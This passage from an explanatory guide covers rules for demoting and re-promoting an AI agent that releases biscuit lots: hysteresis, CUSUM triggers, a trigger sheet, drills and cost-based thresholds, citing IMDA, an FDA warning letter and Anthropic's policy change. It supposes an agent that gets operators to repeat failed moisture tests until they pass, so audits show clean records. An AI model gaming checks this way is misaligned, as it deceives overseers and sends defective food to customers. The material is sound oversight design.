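1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ − 5*p*(1 − *p*)⁴

This is about 2% at a rejection rate of 5% and about 47% at 30%. Since the inspector applies the rule continuously, even the better supplier will eventually move to tightened inspection, after about 128 lots on average, compared with about eight for the worse one.

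The rule for returning to normal inspection, five accepted lots in a row, is weaker. A supplier with a 30% rejection rate has a 17% chance of five acceptances in a row, and it can try again after each rejection. If tightened inspection also rejected 30% of its lots, the supplier would have about a 60% chance of returning to normal inspection before its fifth rejection. It would then go back to tightened inspection after about eight more lots. In practice, tightened inspection rejects more lots, so fewer bad suppliers would return to normal, but some would still switch back and forth.

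### Hysteresis and its cost

Hysteresis, which means requiring a higher score to regain a level than to keep it, reduces this switching. AWS's design scores an agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. The third of its four levels covers scores from 71 to 90. To enter that level, an agent must score at least 76, five points above the floor, for the whole window of 50 actions. It loses the level as soon as its score falls to 71. An agent with a score of 73 therefore keeps its current level, whether that is the second or the third.

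A five-point gap may be too small. If the score were the percentage of the last 50 actions that went well, an agent with a true success rate of 90% would have a standard error of about four points, so chance alone could move its score across the gap fairly often. The AWS score combines five measures and will vary by a different amount, which each organisation would need to measure before choosing the gap. If safety falls below its own limit, the agent is demoted immediately, whatever its total score.

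The biscuit plant already has some hysteresis because its promotion test uses an upper bound. To regain its level, the agent must make no more than 4 minor false releases in 1,000 decisions. An agent with a true error rate of 0.8% is within the 1% band and may keep its level, but it would pass this test only about 10% of the time.

The strict test also fails some good agents. An agent demoted by a false alarm, with a true rate still at 0.4%, would have only a 63% chance of passing. This is another reason to skip the test when an investigation clears the agent. Otherwise, the plant could use a longer test. With 2,000 decisions, an agent can make up to 12 minor false releases and still have an upper bound below 1%, and an agent at 0.4% would pass about 94% of the time. But this takes 20 working days of full review instead of ten. As with any promotion test, the plant must choose the length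 beforehand.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* suggests a cool-down period, a minimum wait before an agent can regain authority. It adds that the record of past demotions must be stored where the agent cannot change it.

### Evidence for regaining a level

The evidence an agent needs depends on why it lost its level.

After a traceable error, the plant has to show that the agent no longer makes that mistake. More ordinary work is poor evidence because the situation that caused the error may be rare. In the earlier search, 12 of 2,000 lots had both a failed test and a retest note, so a new record of 1,000 lots would contain about six. If the agent still misread a quarter of such notes, it would get all six right about 18% of the time. The plant should write 299 altered records with different notes, tests and line numbers. If the agent handles all of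 them correctly, the upper bound on its error rate for such records is about 1%. The repaired agent is also a new version, so it has to pass the replay test on saved lots in case the repair caused new errors. If nobody finds the cause, the plant can restore the agent's earlier autonomy level for other lots but keep requiring approval for any with a retest note.

After drift, the agent needs a new record showing that its error rates are back inside their bands. The plant should start counting on the date of the repair, because starting after the latest error would guarantee that the record begins without errors. Even without a repair, the batch after an alarm will usually have fewer errors, because an unlucky run of errors makes an alarm more likely.

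An unrepaired agent can also seem to improve when the season changes. If damp flour caused the soft lots, errors will fall when the flour dries out in spring and return the next autumn. The plant should therefore restore the agent's autonomy level only after it performs well on damp flour, or restore it only for flour with less than 14% moisture.

After a step change, there may be nothing to repair, but the agent needs checked decisions from the new conditions for the error types the change could affect. For soft biscuits from new ovens, collecting 299 clean lots takes three working days if both lines have new ovens and six if only one does.

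If the plant reverses the change and the old record applies again, the agent can regain its level immediately, but under a new version number. In the trading test, the restored authority was version 3, not version 1. Reusing the old number could make an order approved before the disruption valid again.

The plant should also check whether a demotion gives the agent any new permissions. Suppose it takes line 2 away from the agent but lets it release milk biscuits on line 1 for the first time, to save the technician some work. Under the paper's promotion rule, any change that permits a new action needs evidence for that action, even if the same change removes other permissions.

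### Returning in stages

Once it has the right evidence, the plant could restore autonomy in stages, starting with plain biscuits on one line, and check half of the agent's decisions instead of a fifth. If the rate of minor false releases rose to 1.2% once the agent was back on both lines, the CUSUM with a limit of 3 would detect it in about nine working days with a 50% audit and about 23 with a 20% audit.

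OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the company withdrew access after incidents with a model designed for long tasks, and later restored limited access with added monitoring. Limited access reduces the harm another failure can do, and monitoring makes it more likely that someone will notice the failure early.

If the agent is demoted a second time for the same reason, the plant should conclude that the repair or the test was inadequate. The agent should then stay at the lower level, like a supplier whose lots an inspector has stopped accepting, until somebody has corrected the cause and designed a test that would have caught the last failure.

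## Setting the triggers in advance

People are most likely to accept a demotion rule before the promotion, when nobody yet depends on the time the agent saves. The promotion saves the technician about 6.6 hours of checking a day, and after a few weeks the production manager will have filled those hours with other work. If a control chart then signals a problem in December, the busiest month of the year, a demotion means the technician needs those hours for checking again.

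Nearly every error has a plausible excuse, such as a bad delivery of flour or an unusually strict technician. The earlier rule of five minor false releases in 500 decisions catches a drift to 1.2% in 71% of windows. If managers excuse three errors in ten and don't count them, that falls to 41%.

Writing a trigger down in advance settles what the condition is, though people can still argue about whether the agent met it. The production manager should sign the triggers on the same form that grants the promotion, so that nobody gets the saving from greater autonomy without accepting the conditions for withdrawing it.

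### Failures that no rule foresees

Fixed rules cover only the failures someone anticipated. Suppose the agent starts asking operators to repeat any failed moisture test until it passes. Every released lot then has a passing test on record. The audits find no errors in the paperwork and no equipment has changed, so no trigger fires until customers return soft biscuits.

As well as automatic triggers, the plant therefore needs to let people demote the agent on their own judgement at any time. A technician who notices the repeated tests can lower the agent's level at once without pointing to a rule. But nobody may use judgement to keep the agent at its level after a trigger has fired, because that would bring back the excuses.

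A technician who dislikes the agent could misuse this right, so each such demotion starts as a provisional hold. The technician writes down the reason by the end of the shift, and the quality manager reviews it within ten working days. If the concern was justified, the plant adds a trigger for it.

Software can also stop some actions that nobody foresaw. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends denying an action by default if no approval policy covers it or if the human supervisors are unreachable. Under this rule, the system at the plant would have refused the agent's first request for a repeat test, because requesting tests was not on the agent's list of permitted actions.

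### Choosing a threshold from costs

A more sensitive trigger causes fewer late demotions but more false ones. The plant can choose how sensitive to make it by comparing the costs of the two errors.

A false demotion leads to ten days of full review, which takes about 83 hours. The technician would have spent 17 of those hours on the usual 20% sample, so the demotion adds about 67 hours of work. The plant can compare this with harm by converting the hours to harm points. It scored a false hold at 1 point, so if clearing one takes a technician 20 minutes, 67 hours equal about 200 points.

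If the fault is real, the plant will have to demote the agent sooner or later and pay for the review anyway. Waiting only adds the harm done in the meantime. So if *p* is the probability that the fault is real, *C* the cost of a false demotion and *L* the harm from a late one, the plant should demote when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose the agent starts to miss labels with a crooked logo, and its error rate rises from 0.4% to 1.2%. With a 20% audit, the CUSUM chart takes about 23 working days to detect this, and about 18 extra misprinted lots go out in that time. Now suppose the agent instead starts to miss undeclared allergens, and two affected lots go out before anyone notices.

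| | Misprinted label | Undeclared allergen |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per lot | 10 points | 1,000 points |
| Extra lots released if demotion is late | 18 | 2 |
| Harm from a late demotion | 180 points | 2,000 points |
| Cost of a false demotion | 200 points | 200 points |
| Demote if the probability of a real fault exceeds | 53% | 9% |

For the misprinted label, the plant should wait until a fault is more likely than not, but for the allergen it should act even on a suspicion that is probably wrong. The figure of 1,000 points is too low for an allergen error, which could cause a recall and put someone in hospital, because it equals only 333 hours of a technician's time. At 100,000 points per lot, the threshold falls to 0.1%. The plant doesn't need to settle the exact value, because either figure supports demotion after a single error.

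The plant can turn these probabilities into chart limits. Suppose it initially puts the chance of a labelling fault at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Raising that chance to 53% requires evidence that is about 21 times as likely with the fault as without it. The CUSUM score is approximately the natural logarithm of this ratio, so the limit is ln 21, or about 3, as in the earlier examples. If the plant put the initial chance at only 1%, the limit would be about 4.7. For the allergen, a ratio of only about 2 is enough, and one confirmed error far exceeds that.

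A response that takes less time justifies a more sensitive trigger. A provisional hold that ends after two days takes about 13 extra hours, or 40 points. The threshold for a hold is therefore 18% for the misprinted label and 2% for the allergen. These figures assume that full review prevents all of the harm. If technicians miss some of the errors, *L* should include only the harm from the errors they would catch.

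The plant should also check that the arrangement is worth running. Hydari and colleagues propose adding up an agent's recurring costs, such as monitoring, escalation and revalidation, and dividing by the number of completed transactions. Suppose that in a month of 2,000 lots the plant spends 33 hours on audits, 3 on seeded checks and 10 on investigating alarms, and that one demotion every six months adds an average of 11 hours a month. The total is 57 hours, or 1.7 minutes per lot, compared with 5 minutes for full review. If the figure approached 5 minutes, the plant would do better to leave the agent at *act after approval*.

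### The trigger sheet

The plant puts all its triggers on one sheet:

| Signal | Limit | Data source | New level | Person notified | Time allowed | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical error traced to the agent | 1 | Audits, complaints, detector and label logs | *Act after approval*, or *advise* if the agent misreported the records | Quality manager | 5 minutes | Fault repaired, 299 altered records handled correctly, replay test passed |
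| Serious quality event, cause unknown | 1 | Quality-event log | *Act after approval*, as a provisional hold | Quality manager | 5 minutes, then 10 working days to find the cause | Investigation clears the agent |
| Minor false releases | CUSUM score of 3 | 20% random audit | *Act after approval*, as a provisional hold | Quality manager, process engineer | 1 hour | False alarm confirmed, or cause repaired and 1,000 checked decisions pass the promotion test |
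| Too many false holds | 21 or more in 500 decisions | Investigations of held lots | *Act after approval* | Process engineer | Next shift | Cause repaired and 1,000 checked decisions pass the promotion test |
| Too few false holds | 3 or fewer in 500 decisions | Investigations of held lots | Unchanged, with twice as many audits | Process engineer | Next working day | Sensors and audits found to be sound |
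| Change outside the promotion scope | 1 lot that doesn't match | Change-control form, serial numbers, agent's fingerprint | *Act after approval* for those lots, or *advise* after a model change | Process engineer, IT | Before the first affected lot | New record or replay test, depending on the change |
| Monitoring failure | Under 80% of planned audits in a week, or 5 or fewer of 10 seeded errors caught | Audit log | *Act after approval*, with unchecked lots held | Quality manager, production manager | Next shift | Two weeks of complete audits, and at least 8 of 10 seeded errors caught |
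| Attempted action outside the permitted list | 1 | Warehouse system log | *Advise*, as a provisional hold | Quality manager, IT | Immediate, by software | Cause found and a rule written for the action |
| Concern raised by staff | 1 person with a reason | Shift log | *Act after approval*, as a provisional hold | Quality manager | 5 minutes, with a written reason by the end of the shift | Quality manager's written decision within 10 working days |

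The time allowed starts when the signal appears in the plant's data, even if nobody has read the message yet. If it runs out, the software lowers the level itself. When two triggers fire together, the lower of the two levels applies, and the agent must meet both conditions for return. The agent can read the sheet but must not be able to edit it.

The row on process changes works only if the change-control form is connected to the agent's permissions. Submitting the form lowers the agent's level in the warehouse system from the first affected lot onwards, unless the engineer states that the change affects nothing in the promotion scope, gives a reason and gets the quality unit's agreement. When the level is lowered, a mechanic cannot start without a work permit, which the form prints only after the warehouse system confirms the new level. If the connection fails, the planned work waits, so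 the agent does not carry on under a permission that no longer applies.

Closing the form must not restore the agent's autonomy level. An engineer closes it when the new oven runs properly, which may be weeks before the plant has checked enough lots from that oven.

### Who owns the limits

The quality unit, which approves or rejects products, should own the sheet. It sets the limits and decides when the agent has met a condition for return. Process experts choose the signals, because they know what makes biscuits soft and how fast it happens. IT connects the sheet to the permissions and tests the connection, but cannot change a limit alone. The production manager should comment on the costs before signing, but should not be able to delay a demotion. Each role needs a deputy, since triggers may fire at night.

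The supplier provides logs and notice of model changes, but it should not choose the limits, because an agent that keeps its autonomy is easier to sell. IMDA advises organisations to ask for features such as logs of the agent's tool calls, and to consider a different product or a narrower task if the supplier can't provide them. If the biscuit plant's supplier refused to announce model updates, the plant would have a good reason to keep the agent at *advise*.

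An AI agent could draft a trigger sheet in a minute, which makes it tempting to skip the review. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April 2026 from the US drug regulator, concerns a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs whose owner told inspectors that it used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records. The FDA found that the company had broken the rules by failing to review these documents. The company had also sold drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, which means showing that the process reliably makes what it should. When inspectors pointed this out, the owner said she had not known validation was required because the AI agent never told her.

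A reviewer can spot a wrong number in a draft but will notice a missing requirement only if they already know it. If an agent left the monitoring row off the plant's trigger sheet, the sheet would still look complete. Someone in the quality unit should therefore list the failures that worry them before reading any draft.

The FDA told the company that if it resumed production and used AI for such work, an authorised person in its quality unit would have to review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. Applied to lot release, that condition would rule out *act with sampled review*. But the letter concerns documents written under drug regulations, so it does not bind a biscuit plant. AI was also only part of the problem, as inspectors found insects and filth in the building, and the quality unit had not made sure anyone reviewed batch records before drugs went on sale. NutraIngredients'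 *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) describes the letter as the FDA's fourth to mention AI.

### Singapore's framework on reducing autonomy

IMDA's recommendations include most of the parts of a demotion scheme but do not combine them. The first version, published in January 2026, already advises organisations to define alert thresholds and choose a response to each type of alert. A low-priority alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a high-priority one may require stopping the agent until a person has assessed it. For a catastrophic malfunction, the organisation should consider terminating the agent and switching to a fallback. None of these responses lets the agent keep working with less autonomy and closer review. IMDA also does not suggest numerical limits or conditions for restoring the agent's autonomy.

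Version 1.5 adds a section on change management that lists four kinds of trigger for a review: technical, such as a model update; environmental, such as a change in the business; performance, such as more errors; and regulatory. The biscuit plant's sheet had no regulatory triggers. When the United States added sesame to its list of major allergens in 2023, no oven or recipe had to change, but an agent's record of checking labels against the old list did not cover the new requirement. The plant should add the applicable labelling rules to the promotion scope.

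IMDA also classes "autonomy adjustments" as material changes that may need a full governance review. That makes sense for raising an agent's autonomy. If an organisation also required a review before lowering it, an agent that had just released a dangerous lot would keep its autonomy level until a committee met. The plant's procedure should state that anyone may lower the level immediately and that the review follows.

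One of the framework's case studies describes autonomy tiers at Dayos, a company that automates business software. Dayos scored each type of IT request by how serious a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits some of them every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. Dayos plans to reconsider some of that last group as safeguards improve, but the case study gives no condition for moving a type of request back to an engineer. If a reviewer found that the agent had given several people access to the wrong files, Dayos would have to decide then what to do.

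### Testing the triggers

The plant should test its trigger sheet before relying on it, starting with past incidents. Suppose it has records of 12. For those that happened before it had an agent, it gives the agent the old records and applies the triggers to the agent's answers. The triggers fire in time for ten of the 12 incidents. In the eleventh, a driver loaded the wrong pallet, which had nothing to do with the agent. In the twelfth, a supplier changed the packing film without notice and the biscuits went soft, so the plant adds the film's product code to the promotion scope.

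Past records are less useful for measuring false alarms. With a 20% audit, the CUSUM chart for minor false releases should raise a false alarm about every 330 working days. In a year of 250 working days when the error rate hasn't changed, there would be a 47% chance of no false alarm. Even if false alarms came every 100 days on average, the chance of a year without one would still be 8%. The plant can learn more by simulating thousands of years at the old error rate, with some of the errors clustered by shift.

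Drills test whether people and software carry out a demotion when a trigger fires. In one drill, the quality manager gives the night technician a dummy lot that the agent appears to have released after a failed metal-detector test. The technician confirms the error at 02:00 but doesn't know how to change the agent's level. The quality manager's deputy answers the phone at 02:40, and the system blocks the agent's next release at 02:50. The demotion takes 50 minutes, long enough for the agent to release about five more lots. The plant then gives every technician a button that lowers the level immediately.

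Drills should also cover harder conditions, such as a failed network connection or a manager on leave. But ten successful drills, like ten clean approvals, cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 26%. The plant can test the software much more often by having it try every night to release a dummy lot at an autonomy level that forbids release. IMDA similarly recommends attempting disallowed actions before deploying OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, to check that its restrictions work.

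The plant should then record how each live alarm turned out. If it holds the agent whenever there is at least a 9% chance of an allergen fault, up to ten holds in eleven may be false. The plant accepted that rate when it set the threshold, and should keep this in mind when someone complains about false alarms.

### Changing the rules under pressure

Some triggers will need to change, because the first limits are based on guesses about costs and error rates. But people will usually ask to loosen a trigger just after it has fired, when they have the most to gain.

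The plant can limit this by forbidding anyone to loosen a trigger while it is keeping the agent at a lower level. At other times, the quality unit may approve a looser limit if someone shows which original assumption was wrong, and the new limit takes effect after 30 days. A stricter limit can apply immediately. For a year after a change, the software also applies the old limit to the same data, so the plant can see if it would have caught a drift earlier, say by two weeks. As with small process changes, reviewers should compare each proposal with the original sheet, because a limit that rises by a fifth each year doubles in about four years.

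The same pressure affects much larger commitments. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had pledged to pause developing its AI models if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the revised policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. It also argued that a company may be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone.

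These reasons may be correct. A pause that only sends customers to less careful developers could do more harm than good, and Anthropic changed the rule openly instead of quietly ignoring it. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge, and competition is one of the main pressures such a commitment has to withstand. If a company would abandon a rule once its rivals caught up, it should say so in the rule from the start, so that others know how much to rely on it.

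Anthropic could also revise the pledge without anyone else's consent. The biscuit plant could do the same with its trigger sheet if the sheet were only an internal document, and a manager could argue for looser limits because rival bakeries check fewer lots. To make this harder, the plant could include the sheet in its supermarket contracts and require the customer's consent to loosen any limit on critical errors.
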